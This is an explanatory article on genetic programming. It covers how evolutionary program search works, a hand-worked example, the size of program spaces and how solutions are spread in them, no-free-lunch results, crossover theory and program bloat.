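# Genetic programming and evolutionary program search: how it finds programs, and what it needs in order to meet a goal

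## How a run of genetic programming works

Genetic programming produces computer programs by random change and selection. A run begins with a population of random programs. The system runs each one on a task, scores the result, and makes a new population by copying, altering and recombining the programs that scored better. After a number of these rounds, called generations, it returns the best program it has found. The person who sets up the run has to specify how to score programs, but does not need to know in advance what a good program would contain.

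The method belongs to evolutionary computation, a family of search techniques that borrow selection and inheritance from Darwinian evolution. What marks it out within the family, according to McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, is that it evolves executable structures: the system treats them as data when it cuts them up and as code when it scores them. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, give the loop in a few lines, which come to this:

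1. Build a population of random programs.
2. Run every program on the task and turn its behaviour into a number, its fitness.
3. Pick parents at random, with odds that favour the better scores.
4. Make new programs from the parents, mostly by crossover (combining parts of two) and sometimes by mutation (changing part of one).
5. Go back to step 2, until some program is good enough or the allotted generations run out. Return the best program so far.

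Each program in the population is called a candidate. The fitness function is the rule for scoring candidates, and the evaluator is the code that runs each candidate and computes its score. Crossover and mutation are together called variation. Because chance enters at nearly every step, a run cannot guarantee a result.

### Programs as trees

Most random edits to ordinary source code produce code that will not run. Genetic programming usually avoids this by storing each program as a tree. The tree for max(x + x, x + 3y) has max at the root, an addition on each of the two branches below, and variables and constants as leaves. The leaves are called terminals, and the inner nodes are called functions. The same tree can be written on one line, with each function before its arguments, as (max (+ x x) (+ x (× 3 y))).

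To run the tree, the evaluator works out the arguments of a node before the node itself. With x = 2 and y = 1 the left branch gives 4, the right branch gives 5, and the program returns 5. Every branch is a complete expression with a value of its own. One can therefore cut out any branch, put another in its place, and still have a tree that runs, provided the functions meet a condition that comes up below. (Some systems evolve lists of instructions or graphs instead.)

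### Five decisions before the run

In the standard form of genetic programming, developed by the Stanford computer scientist John Koza, the user takes five steps before a run. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, by Koza and Poli, lists them: choose the variables and constants, choose the functions, write the fitness function, set the run parameters, and decide when to stop and how to identify the result.

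The first two choices make up the primitive set, the parts the system can use to build candidate programs. This set is normally a small language made for the problem rather than a general-purpose programming language. For a robot that mops floors, the functions might be move, turn and swish the mop. For an electrical circuit, they might insert transistors and capacitors, so that running the program builds the circuit.

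Because crossover can put any branch in any slot, Koza requires the primitive set to have a property he calls closure. Poli and colleagues divide closure into type consistency and evaluation safety. Type consistency means that every function must accept whatever any other function or terminal can return. An ordinary "if" doesn't meet this requirement among numeric functions, because it expects a true-or-false test and a random tree may give it a sum. A version that takes four numbers a, b, c and d, and returns c when a is less than b and d otherwise, avoids the problem. Evaluation safety means that no combination of primitives may crash when run. This is usually achieved with protected functions. For example, protected division returns 1 when the divisor is 0, and a robot's "move ahead" does nothing when there is a wall in front. One could instead let faulty programs crash and give them a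 very bad score, but if most of the population crashes, most programs have the same score and there is little basis for selection.

The primitive set should also be sufficient, meaning that some combination of its members solves the problem. AND, OR and NOT, together with the input variables, can express every Boolean function of those inputs, so they suffice for any Boolean task. The four arithmetic operations with x and a few whole numbers can express only ratios of polynomials, so a run with that set can at best approximate the exponential function. Unless theory or experience settles the matter, nobody can be sure in advance that a set is sufficient. A user can add a few extra functions to be safe. According to Poli and colleagues, this seldom slows the search much, though it sometimes biases it in unexpected ways.

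The fitness function determines which of the programs that the primitive set makes possible count as good. Poli and colleagues describe it as the primary and often the only way to state the problem's requirements to the system. In an example from Koza and Poli, one fitness function leads the search toward a circuit that amplifies a signal, while another leads it toward a circuit that filters out low frequencies, even though the available components are the same. If the user cares about something that the score does not measure, no other part of the loop will select for it.

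Koza and Poli call the last two steps administrative. The parameters include the population size, the share of new programs that each operation produces (traditionally about 90% from crossover and 1% from mutation, with most of the rest copied unchanged), and usually a cap on program size. The cap limits bloat, the tendency of programs to grow without a matching gain in score.

### One generation by hand

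Koza and Poli work through a run that readers can follow on paper, and Poli and colleagues repeat it with slightly different settings. The task is to find a program whose output equals x² + x + 1 for every x from −1 to 1. The terminals are x and random constants between −5 and 5, and the functions are addition, subtraction, multiplication and protected division. The population has four programs.

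To make a random tree, the system picks a root and fills in arguments until every branch ends in a terminal. Under the "full" method, it picks only functions until it reaches a depth limit, so all the leaves are at the same depth. Under the "grow" method, it picks from the whole primitive set, so a branch may end early. Koza's usual recipe makes half the population with each method, using a range of depth limits for variety. In this example, the system generates the following four trees.

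| Candidate | Its tree | Error as an area | Errors summed over 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | (− (+ x 1) 0) | 0.67 | 7.7 |
| x² + 1 | (+ 1 (× x x)) | 1.00 | 11.0 |
| 2 | (+ 2 0) | 1.70 | 17.98 |
| x | (× x (− −1 −2)) | 2.67 | 28.7 |

The score is the area between the candidate's curve and the target's, so lower is better and zero is perfect. For x + 1, the gap at each point is x², and the area under x² from −1 to 1 is 2/3. For x² + 1, the gap is the absolute value of x, and the area is 1. For x, the gap is x² + 1, and the area is 8/3. (Koza and Poli print 1.67 for the constant program 2, which is slightly off.) In most problems of this kind nobody can compute the area exactly, so the evaluator adds up the errors at sample points. Poli and colleagues use 21 points, spaced 0.1 apart. Each point is a test case, meaning one input with a way to judge the output. The area and the summed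 error rank the four candidates in the same order.

The system then selects parents, most commonly by tournament selection, in which it draws a few candidates at random and makes the best one a parent. If it draws two different candidates each time, there are six possible pairs. The program x + 1 wins all three of its pairs, x² + 1 wins two, the constant 2 wins only against x, and x wins none. Their chances of becoming a parent in any one tournament are therefore 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0.

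Only the order of the errors matters here. If the error of x + 1 were a thousand times smaller, its chance would still be 1/2, and this keeps one unusually good candidate from filling the next generation with its offspring. Poli and colleagues' version of the example uses roulette-wheel selection, which lacks this protection because a parent's chance is proportional to its fitness. A weakness of tournaments, as Xie and Zhang point out in *Sampling Issues of Tournament Selection in Genetic Programming*, is that some candidates enter many of them while others enter none. With a population of a thousand and a thousand tournaments of two, about 13.5% of the candidates never compete.

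The new generation has four places. A copy of x + 1 takes the first.

Mutation fills the second slot. Suppose the program (+ 2 0), which always returns 2, has won its tournament against x. Subtree mutation picks a node at random, removes the branch that starts there, and grows a new random branch in its place. Here it picks the leaf 2 and happens to grow (÷ x x), which gives (+ (÷ x x) 0). That program returns 1 everywhere, even at x = 0, where ordinary division would have failed. The error drops from 1.70 to 1.00, but only by luck, because subtree mutation does not favour changes that help.

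Crossover fills the last two places, with x + 1 and x² + 1 as parents. It picks a node in each tree and swaps the branches that start there. Suppose it picks the addition in (− (+ x 1) 0) and the first x in (+ 1 (× x x)). One child is (− x 0), which is just x. The other is (+ 1 (× (+ x 1) x)), which multiplies out to x² + x + 1. Its error is zero, so the run stops and returns it.

The constant 1 in the answer was already in the x² + 1 parent. The 1 that crossover moved became the x term, but only because it landed underneath a multiplication by x. What a branch contributes therefore depends a good deal on where it lands. Both accounts simplify this by explaining the success as a union of good traits, with the x² coming from one parent and the x and the 1 from the other.

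### Why thousands are usual

Four candidates are enough here because the answer has only seven nodes and two of the starting programs together contain all its parts. The run was still lucky. Those two trees have five nodes each, so there are 25 pairs of cutting points, and seven of those pairs produce the exact answer in one of the children. Tournaments of two select these trees as parents a third of the time, so if every node is equally likely to be the cutting point, a single crossover has about a 9% chance of producing the answer. Most systems follow Koza and cut at functions 90% of the time, because crossover otherwise tends to swap only two leaves. That rule lowers the chance here to 3.5%.

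Koza and Poli call their example contrived and its one-generation success atypical. A harder target needs parts that four random trees are unlikely to contain. Crossover can only rearrange what the population already holds, and mutation adds new material slowly. A small population also loses material quickly. The system draws four parents to make this generation, and there is a 20% chance that none of them is x² + 1, which would remove the only x² term from the population.

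Poli and colleagues recommend a population of at least 500 candidates and say that people often use many more, while Koza and Poli speak of thousands or millions. Runs are short, typically ten to fifty generations, because most of the productive searching happens in the early ones. Evaluation time usually limits the population size. Multiplying the number of runs, the number of generations, the population size, the average program size and the number of test cases gives a rough estimate of the computation required. One run of 50 generations, with 1,000 candidates of 30 nodes each and 21 test cases, requires 31.5 million node evaluations. The folk wisdom is to make the population as large as possible, but some practitioners prefer many runs with much smaller populations.

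### Where the method came from

The idea is almost as old as the stored-program computer. In 1948 Alan Turing listed "genetical or evolutionary search" among the kinds of search that machine intelligence researchers would have to study. Two years later, as McDermott and O'Reilly recount, Turing spelled out the analogy. The structure of a machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. In 1958 Richard Friedberg tried automatic program search on a real computer. The system tried many programs and, for each location in the program, chose the instruction that had most often been associated with success. It failed several hundred thousand times before it first succeeded at one of the simplest tasks available. In the follow-up *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North compared runs with and without instruction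 scoring and concluded that scoring can help. However, this method scores each instruction separately, even though an instruction's usefulness depends on its neighbours.

In the 1960s Lawrence Fogel evolved finite-state machines, which move between a fixed number of internal states as they read symbols. McDermott and O'Reilly consider this probably the first successful genetic programming. In 1981 Richard Forsyth evolved small tree-shaped programs to classify crime-scene evidence for the UK Home Office. In 1985 Nichael Cramer also used trees to evolve a function that multiplies two numbers, written in a small language made for the purpose. The modern field dates from Koza's 1992 book, which combined trees with subtree crossover and applied them to a long list of test problems. Koza kept mutation to a minimum there to show that the system was doing something other than random search.

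### Genetic algorithms and gradient training

Genetic programming extends an older technique, the genetic algorithm, whose candidates are typically fixed-length strings that encode a solution. For the task above, a genetic algorithm might evolve strings that encode the numbers a, b and c in ax² + bx + c, with crossover exchanging stretches at matching positions. That encoding limits the answer to a quadratic before the search begins, whereas genetic programming lets the search determine the answer's size and shape.

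Gradient training, the method used to train neural networks, also starts from a fixed structure with numerical parameters to adjust. It computes how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error, then shifts them all a little in the direction that lowers it. Marvin Minsky described the general technique, which he called hill-climbing, in his 1961 paper *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He saw its great advantage as the fact that the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. The technique requires a score that varies fairly smoothly with the parameters.

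The structure of a program tree can't be adjusted smoothly in this way. Changing the addition in (− (+ x 1) 0) to a multiplication gives x, whose error is four times as large, and there is no operation halfway between addition and multiplication. Changing the subtraction to an addition leaves the error unchanged. Minsky named this pattern the "Mesa Phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills, and thought it a more basic obstacle in hard problems than the false peaks that people usually worried about. Genetic programming can at least be used on such problems, because it needs only a score for each candidate and no slope.

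A score can direct a search only if something connects the good trials to new ones worth making. Minsky observed that without this connection, a rule for telling the better of two trials gives no advantage over trying everything. In genetic programming, variation provides the connection, because a child usually keeps part of a parent's tree. In newer systems, a language model writes the altered program instead. How much this helps depends on how the good programs are distributed among all those that the primitive set allows.

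## How large the space of programs is and how good programs are spread in it

### Counting the programs

Suppose every function takes two arguments, as the four arithmetic operations do. A tree with n function nodes then has n + 1 terminals, because putting a function where a terminal stood removes one terminal and adds two. To count the possible shapes, take the one-line notation and write F for every function and T for every terminal, so that (+ 1 (× x x)) becomes FTFTT. There are (2n+1)!/(n!(n+1)!) ways to put n F's and n + 1 T's in a row. Most of these rows are not trees. TFFTT, for example, is already complete after its first letter and has four letters left over. But if one joins a row into a ring, exactly one of the 2n + 1 starting points on the ring gives a valid tree. Dividing by 2n + 1 therefore leaves the number of shapes, which mathematicians call the nth Catalan number:

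C(n) = (2n)! / (n! (n+1)!)

Each function node can hold any of b functions and each leaf any of t terminals, so the number of programs with n function nodes is

C(n) · bⁿ · tⁿ⁺¹

A program tree built from the four arithmetic functions and two terminals (x and the constant 1), with 15 function nodes, has 31 nodes. There are 9,694,845 possible tree shapes, about 1.07 billion ways to fill in the functions and 65,536 ways to fill in the terminals, which makes about 6.8 × 10²⁰ programs. Testing them all at a million evaluations a second would take about 22 million years. Adding one more function node multiplies the number of programs by about 29. For large trees this factor approaches 4bt, where b is the number of functions and t is the number of terminals, or 32 here. A run of 50 generations with 1,000 candidates each tests at most 50,000 programs, or about one in 14 quadrillion of those with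 15 function nodes.

### Many programs, few behaviours

Many of these programs compute the same function. For example, (+ x 1) and (+ 1 x) are different trees with identical outputs, and adding x − x to either one gives a longer tree with the same outputs. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) describes an extreme case. Its programs are lists of six instructions, each of which combines two of five registers (memory cells) using one of four Boolean operations and writes the result to one of two registers. That gives 2 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 200 possible instructions and 200⁶, or 6.4 × 10¹³, programs. The programs take three true-or-false inputs, so there are only 256 functions they could compute, an average of 250 billion programs per function.

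The same thing happens in symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits given data points. In *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, Olivetti de Franca and colleagues (2024) enumerated whole spaces of short expressions, with limits of 10 to 20 nodes, and used algebraic rules to rewrite each expression in a standard form to find duplicates. There were orders of magnitude fewer distinct expressions than expressions in total. Genetic programming visited only a small fraction of them and kept re-evaluating equivalent ones. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that up to 60% of the expressions a search visits are repeats.

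Programs are distributed very unevenly among functions, so the average of 250 billion programs per function is a poor guide to the number that compute any particular function. Langdon and Poli (1998) measured this unevenness in *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*. They built trees from AND, OR, NAND and NOR over three inputs, evaluated every tree of up to 13 nodes, and sampled 10 million trees at each of a range of greater lengths. For each function, they recorded the share of trees of each length that compute it. The share is zero while the trees are too short to express the function, then rises quickly and levels off, after which it changes little with length. For very easy functions, the share starts high and falls before it levels off.

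The levels differ by orders of magnitude. Constant functions are common, and parity functions, which depend on whether the number of true inputs is even or odd, are the rarest. With six inputs, 18.6% of the sampled programs returned the same value for every input. On six-input parity, which has 64 test cases, about 90% of programs got exactly 32 right, and no sampled program got more than 37.

The shape of a typical tree explains much of this. In 55% of the 31-node shapes counted above, one of the root's two arguments is a single terminal. If the root is AND and that terminal is false, the program returns false whatever the other 29 nodes compute. A few inputs near the root therefore tend to determine the output, whereas parity depends equally on every input. Langdon and Poli found parity functions more often among full trees, where all the leaves are equally deep, and far more often once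 they added exclusive-or to the primitive set. A function's rarity therefore depends on the primitives as well as on the function itself. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) lists a similar bias among the recurring properties of biological maps from genes to traits: most genetic variants produce one of a few outcomes, and simple outcomes are exponentially favoured.

### Where the limit holds

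In a tutorial on the foundations of genetic programming, Langdon proves the limit for linear programs, which are lists of instructions executed in order. Running a random list is a Markov process because the next state of the memory depends only on the present state and the instruction drawn. Under mild conditions, the starting state has less and less effect on the probabilities of later states.

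The smallest example is a machine with one bit of memory and four equally likely instructions, which set the bit to 0, set it to 1, flip it, or leave it alone. The bit holds the input at the start and the output at the end. The output depends on the input only if the program contains neither of the two setting instructions, which has probability (1/2)ˡ for a program of l instructions. With ten instructions, the output depends on the input in only one program in 1,024.

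A program's input is part of its starting state, so a program whose final state doesn't depend on its starting state ignores its input. Almost all long linear programs therefore return the same output for every input if their instructions can overwrite the inputs and lose information. If the inputs are protected from overwriting, linear programs behave much like trees. On a reversible computer, where no instruction destroys information, every reversible function becomes equally likely as programs get longer, and the share of programs that solve a problem is exponentially small but not zero.

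The proofs cover trees without side effects and linear programs without loops. The program length needed to come close to the limit varies greatly between machines. For a machine that can only count up and down, it grows exponentially with the size of the memory. For a machine with the four Boolean operations, much shorter programs are enough.

Where the limit holds, allowing longer programs does not make solutions scarcer, because the number of solutions grows exponentially with length, at the same rate as the number of programs. The share of programs that solve the task is therefore a better measure of difficulty than the size of the space.

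### Other ways to write a program

That share can change enormously with how programs are written down. For example, to compute x¹⁶ with the four arithmetic functions, x and 1, a tree has to multiply sixteen copies of x together. This takes 15 multiplications, so the smallest solutions have the 31 nodes counted above. They can have any shape, but every function must be × and every terminal must be x, so about one 31-node tree in 7 × 10¹³ is a solution.

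Cartesian genetic programming stores a program as a graph instead. The graph is a numbered list of nodes, each with a function that takes its arguments from the program's inputs or earlier nodes. Several later nodes can use the same result. Four nodes are enough to compute x¹⁶, since the first can square x and each later node can square the previous result. The first node has 4 × 2² = 16 possible settings, the second 4 × 3² = 36, the third 64 and the fourth 100. If the last node gives the output, there are about 3.7 million such programs, and one of them is the solution. This comparison favors graphs because the task has a lot of repeated work and the size limit fits the answer. On a task with nothing to reuse, the gain would be much smaller.

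The linear programs described earlier can also reuse results by reading a register more than once. They contain dead code too, instructions whose results are overwritten before they are read. Cartesian programs have dead code as well, since a node may have no path to the output.

Grammar-based systems use rules to restrict the space. A grammar might define a number as x, a constant, a sum of two numbers, or "if test then number else number", and a test as a comparison of two numbers. This allows the ordinary "if", which the closure requirement rules out in simple tree systems. In grammatical evolution, the best-known variant, each candidate is a list of integers used to choose among the rules. If three rules are available and the next integer is 17, the system divides 17 by three and uses the remainder, 2, to pick the third rule (counting from zero). A grammar can also encode assumptions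 about the task, for instance that the answer must be a sum of simple terms. If an assumption is wrong, the space no longer contains the solution.

Push, a language that Lee Spector designed for evolution, has a separate stack for each type of data. An instruction takes its arguments from the top of the relevant stacks and puts its result back on one of them. If the arguments are missing, it does nothing, so any sequence of instructions runs, even when the program uses many types. For example, the program "2 3 + x ×" leaves 5x on top of the number stack. Moving the + to the front gives "+ 2 3 x ×", where the + has no effect because the stack is empty, and the result is 3x. Push programs can also manipulate code as data, which makes loops and recursion possible.

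### Searching blindly

The simplest way to search any of these spaces is to draw programs at random. If a fraction p of them solve the task, finding one takes 1/p draws on average. At a million draws a second, finding a program that computes x¹⁶ would take a little over two years with 31-node trees and under four seconds with four-node graphs.

Random sampling sometimes rivals genetic programming. One standard benchmark asks for a program that steers an artificial ant along a winding trail of 89 food pellets, using moves, turns and a test for food ahead. In Langdon's comparison, Koza's genetic programming needed an effort of about 450,000 programs, while random sampling of 18-node programs needed 400,000. However, Langdon knew from mapping the space beforehand that 18 nodes was a favourable length. Random sampling needed 4.7 million programs at 500 nodes, and 15 million with the usual recipe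 for random starting trees. Langdon and Poli report that Koza found genetic programming better than random search on all but a few of the simplest of the 256 three-input Boolean functions.

One can also enumerate programs, shortest first. With the same primitives, there are only 5,394 trees of seven nodes or fewer, and they include programs for x² + x + 1, the target of the worked example in the previous section. But a short program may run for a very long time, and an enumeration that runs each program to completion can get stuck on it. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that limits running time as well as length. Let ℓ(p) be the length of program p in bits, in a code where no program is the beginning of another. In phase i, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the search runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − ℓ(p)) steps, halving the time for each extra bit of length, and checks any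 result.

The code guarantees that the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs is at most 1. Phase i therefore costs at most 2^i steps, and all the phases up to i cost less than 2^(i+1). A program that solves the task in τ steps, checking included, gets enough time in the first phase for which i ≥ ℓ(p) + log₂ τ. This gives

total cost < 4 · 2^ℓ(p) · τ

and the bound holds for whichever solution makes the right-hand side smallest. For a given program, the factor 4 · 2^ℓ(p) stays the same however large the inputs become, and in that sense Levin's search is as fast as the fastest solution up to a constant. The constant is the trouble. It takes about 69 bits to single out one of the 31-node trees, and 2⁶⁹ is roughly 6 × 10²⁰, so the size of the space comes back as a multiplier. Levin's search also makes no use of partial success. It needs only a check for correct answers, and a program that passes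 63 of 64 test cases counts for no more than one that passes none.

### Programs that never stop

Levin's rationing also handles programs that run forever. Arithmetic trees always finish, after one step per node, but once the primitive set includes loops, jumps or recursion, a candidate may never finish, and an evaluator that waits for it will stall the whole run.

No general test can remove such candidates in advance. Suppose a tester could correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program would stop. One could then write a program that runs the tester on itself, loops forever if the tester predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The tester would be wrong about that program. Turing proved in 1936 that this problem, called the halting problem, is undecidable. In practice, the evaluator counts steps and cuts a program off at a fixed limit, then either gives it the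 worst score or scores what it has done so far.

For random programs, the time limit can be fairly short. Langdon and Poli (2006), in *The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures*, analysed a small machine language with additions, copies and jumps. The share of random programs of length L that halt is of the order of 1/√L, and those that halt execute of the order of √L instructions. This suggests that at a length of 10,000, roughly one program in a hundred halts, after about a hundred instructions. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* also supports using a short limit, on more general grounds. But a program that solves a hard task is not random and may need a long time to run, so a limit that discards few programs overall can still discard the right one. The limit also affects which programs score well. Langdon notes that in the ant benchmark, the combination of the time limit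 and a grid with wraparound edges gives high scores to "dumb" programs.

### Whether any search can do better than chance

A search that learns from scores ought to beat blind sampling, but the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, seems to rule that out. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, state a sharpened version. There is a finite set of programs and a finite set of possible scores. A problem f assigns a score to each program. A search algorithm picks the next program on the basis of the programs and scores seen so far, and never picks the same one twice. Let Y(f, m, a) be the first m scores that algorithm a obtains on problem f, and let c be any measure of performance computed from those scores, such as the best of them. A set F of problems is closed under permutation if shuffling the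 scores of any problem in F among the programs always gives another problem in F. Then, for any two algorithms a and b, any measure c, any number of trials m and any value k,

number of f in F with c(Y(f, m, a)) = k  equals  number of f in F with c(Y(f, m, b)) = k

if and only if F is closed under permutation.

The set of all possible problems is closed in this way, so over that set every algorithm performs like random sampling. Drawing a problem uniformly at random from the set is equivalent to giving each program an independent random score when the search first tries it, so the scores seen so far carry no information about the rest. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, over all problems, an algorithm that always moves towards better scores does no better than one designed to do as badly as possible.

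Whether this matters depends on whether the problems people actually pose form a closed set. Igel and Toussaint show that closed sets are extremely rare. With eight points to search and two possible scores, their formula gives 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷ possible sets. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, objects that rarity alone proves little, since nobody draws problems of interest at random from all the possible sets. Igel and Toussaint also give a better argument, which is that a set cannot be closed if the scores of neighbouring points never differ by the largest possible amount, because some shuffle would put the best and worst scores next to each other.

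*Free lunches for function and program induction* (Poli, Graff and McPhee, 2009) gives a more direct argument for program search. In symbolic regression, a program's error is the distance between its outputs and the target outputs. If the outputs on all the test cases are treated as coordinates, each program is a point, and so is the target. The target then lies on a sphere centred on each program, with that program's error as the radius. In a regression problem, all these spheres meet at the target. If the errors are shuffled among the programs, the spheres generally no longer share a point, so no target could have produced the shuffled errors. The set of regression problems is therefore not closed under shuffling, and the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to it.

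McDermott gives a Boolean example with two inputs, four test cases and AND as the target. The program AND scores 4, OR scores 2 and "NOT the first input" scores 1. If the last two scores are swapped, the table matches no target, because a score of 4 for AND means that the target is AND, and OR must then score 2. Duplicate programs show more quickly that a shuffled table can match no target, because x + x and 2 × x always receive the same score and a shuffle can give them different ones.

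These arguments remove an obstacle, but they do not show that genetic programming is better than random sampling on any given task. Some structure in the problem does not guarantee an advantage either. McDermott describes a trap made by swapping the scores of the best and worst points in a well-behaved problem. The new problem is almost as simple to describe as the old one, but a search that follows good scores now heads for the point with the worst score.

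## When changing and selecting programs leads to better ones

Following good scores beats blind sampling only if programs that are one change apart tend to have related scores. Researchers describe this with a fitness landscape, which consists of every program's score and a record of which programs are one change apart. In the usual picture, each program is a place on a map, its score is the height of the ground, and the search climbs. Langdon cautions that this picture suits two dimensions and small mutations, and that crossover is hard to fit into it. The representation and the kind of variation determine which programs are neighbours. The same programs with the same scores form one landscape under subtree mutation and another under point mutation, which swaps a single primitive for another that takes the same number of arguments. Under crossover, the programs within reach of a candidate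 also depend on the rest of the population.

### Small edits with large effects

Locality is the property that small changes to code make small changes to behaviour. Program trees have it only in places. The program that solved the worked example, (+ 1 (× (+ x 1) x)), computes x² + x + 1 exactly. Raising its first constant from 1 to 1.1 shifts every output by 0.1 and raises the error, measured as an area, from 0 to 0.2. Changing the multiplication to a subtraction also alters only one of the seven nodes, but the program then computes 1 + (x + 1) − x, which is 2 whatever x is. *Genetic Programming with Local Scoring* (2022) notes that small changes in code often have a major effect on behaviour, so a typical mutation lowers the score.

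Grammatical evolution can make small changes more disruptive, because the meaning of each integer in its list depends on those before it. Suppose the rules for a number are x (rule 0), a constant (rule 1), a sum of two numbers (rule 2) and an if-expression (rule 3). The list 6, 4, 8 leaves remainders of 2, 0 and 0 when divided by four, which gives x + x. If mutation turns the 6 into an 8, the first choice is x, which completes the program, and the system ignores the rest of the list. Systems that store the grammar's choices as a tree avoid this, but *Automating the Design of Multigrid Methods with Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2023) says that nobody can predict in general which variant will give the better outcome. According to *How Santa Fe Ants Evolve* (2013), Hugosson and colleagues tried other encodings for grammatical evolution, got neither higher locality nor better performance,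 and questioned whether higher locality would help.

One can also build locality into the variation. Geometric semantic genetic programming, surveyed in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2018), does this for Boolean functions by picking a random combination of inputs and adding code that forces the output to true or false for that combination alone. Each mutation therefore changes at most one row of the truth table, and every imperfect program has a mutation that improves it. On six-input parity, where random trees almost never score above half, a search that starts with 32 of the 64 rows right would need about 520 mutations on average. But the search fills in the truth table row by row, and the number of rows doubles with each extra input. Every child also contains its whole parent plus the new code, so the system has to keep simplifying its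 programs. *Continuous Program Search* instead learns a space in which the distance between two programs reflects how differently they behave. Language models are another source of better-informed variation because, as *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) points out, their edits take account of what the code means.

### What crossover contributes

The traditional explanation of why crossover works is the building-block account. Selection multiplies small pieces of code that raise the score, and crossover assembles them into larger ones. The schema theorem, which John Holland first proved for genetic algorithms, gives part of this account a mathematical form. A schema is a pattern that many programs share, for instance "contains the branch (× x x)". Let m(H, t) be the number of candidates in generation t that match schema H, f(H, t) their average fitness, F(t) the average fitness of the whole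 population, and d the probability that variation breaks the pattern. If a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, then

expected m(H, t+1) ≥ m(H, t) · (f(H, t) / F(t)) · (1 − d)

Suppose programs with the pattern score 20% above average. If variation breaks the pattern 10% of the time, the expected number of programs with it grows by at least 8% in one generation. At 30%, the theorem guarantees only that the expected number falls by no more than 16%.

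The theorem is too weak to support the building-block account. It covers only one generation, and a pattern's advantage shrinks as it spreads and raises the average. The inequality also leaves out the copies of a pattern that variation creates. Langdon, Poli and colleagues (2008), in *Genetic Programming: An Introduction and Tutorial*, report that later theory replaced it with exact formulas for nearly every crossover that swaps branches. But they add that schema theories don't describe how fitness is distributed among programs, so two patterns that are each above average may still make a bad program together. *How Santa Fe Ants Evolve* says the artificial ant problem is hard partly because solutions are not assembled from above-average building blocks.

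A more direct test replaces the second parent with a newly generated random program. This "headless chicken" crossover grafts in random code, so it amounts to subtree mutation. If ordinary crossover works by passing on tested parts, it should clearly beat this control. Peter Angeline compared the two in 1997 and found that the control did about as well, which suggests that ordinary crossover often acts as a large random mutation. Lissovoi and Oliveto mention a similar result for the MAX benchmark, where the task is to build the largest possible number from a constant within a size limit. Simple mutation solves this problem easily, and crossover brings no significant benefit.

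As the worked example showed, a branch that was useful in one tree may do something else in another. Defenders of crossover can reply that a branch from a selected parent is not a typical random branch, and that some forms of crossover are less disruptive. One-point crossover cuts both trees at the same position, within the region where their shapes match. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) cites measurements by Poli and Langdon in which one-point crossover was as disruptive as standard crossover at the start of a run but much less disruptive later. The sceptics' case is strongest against standard subtree crossover. A successful run with standard crossover is evidence for building blocks only if the same run does worse with random second parents.

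### Why programs grow

Bloat often sets in quickly, after some generations in which the average program size hardly changes. An equation shows what must be true for it to happen. Let s be a candidate's size and f its fitness, and suppose again that the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to fitness. The average size of the selected parents is then the average of s × f divided by the average of f. Subtree crossover removes as much code as it inserts, on average, so the children have the same expected average size as their parents. Subtracting the present average size gives

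expected change in average size = Cov(s, f) / (average of f)

where Cov(s, f), the covariance, is positive when larger candidates tend to be fitter. For other selection rules, f stands for the expected number of times that a candidate becomes a parent. In the four-candidate example, the trees have 5, 5, 3 and 5 nodes, an average of 4.5. Their chances of selection are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, so the average parent has 4.67 nodes, and the population should grow by a sixth of a node in one generation.

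Programs therefore grow when selection favours larger ones, and Langdon, Poli and colleagues review four theories of why it might. The first is that subtree crossover leaves the average size unchanged but produces many tiny programs, including single nodes. These can solve almost nothing, so selection discards them and the average rises. The second concerns inactive code, such as a branch multiplied by zero. Inactive branches tend to be small and low in the tree. When crossover replaces one, the child keeps its parent's score, but the new branch is usually larger than the old one. A related theory is that programs with plenty of inactive code have children that behave like them, which helps preserve a good score. The last is that far more long programs than short ones have any given score, so the search drifts towards long ones. The four theories are compatible, and none has settled on its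 own why programs grow.

The most common remedy, apart from a cap on size, is parsimony pressure, which subtracts a penalty c × s from the fitness. The equation can be used to set c. If c equals Cov(s, f) divided by the variance of s, the covariance between size and penalised fitness is zero, and the expected average size does not change. A much larger penalty favours tiny programs that do nothing useful. A milder version uses size only to break ties between equal scores. Other remedies change how new programs are made. Size-fair crossover limits the size of the incoming branch, and hoist mutation replaces a branch with a smaller part of that branch, so the program always shrinks.

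### Edits that change nothing

Large programs have the opposite problem to fragility, since changes inside them often don't affect their output. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) evolved programs for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Langdon took one tree from each of ten runs, which lasted 1,000 generations with no size limit. The trees had between 771 and 131,159 nodes, and five were perfect on all 20 test cases. Langdon then reran the trees, each time replacing the value at one node, on one test case, with a random integer. The output didn't change in 99.7% of 9.7 million trials. Adding 1 to the value instead gave almost the same result.

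The chance that a disruption reaches the output falls exponentially with depth. On average, between 14 and 23 nested functions reduce it a hundredfold. Langdon attributes this to computing destroying information. An addition that returns 8 may have received 3 and 5 or 2 and 6, but the functions above it in the tree receive only the 8. A multiplication by zero blocks every change in its other argument. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes the extreme case, in which a branch returns the same value whatever its leaves contain, so a constant could replace it.

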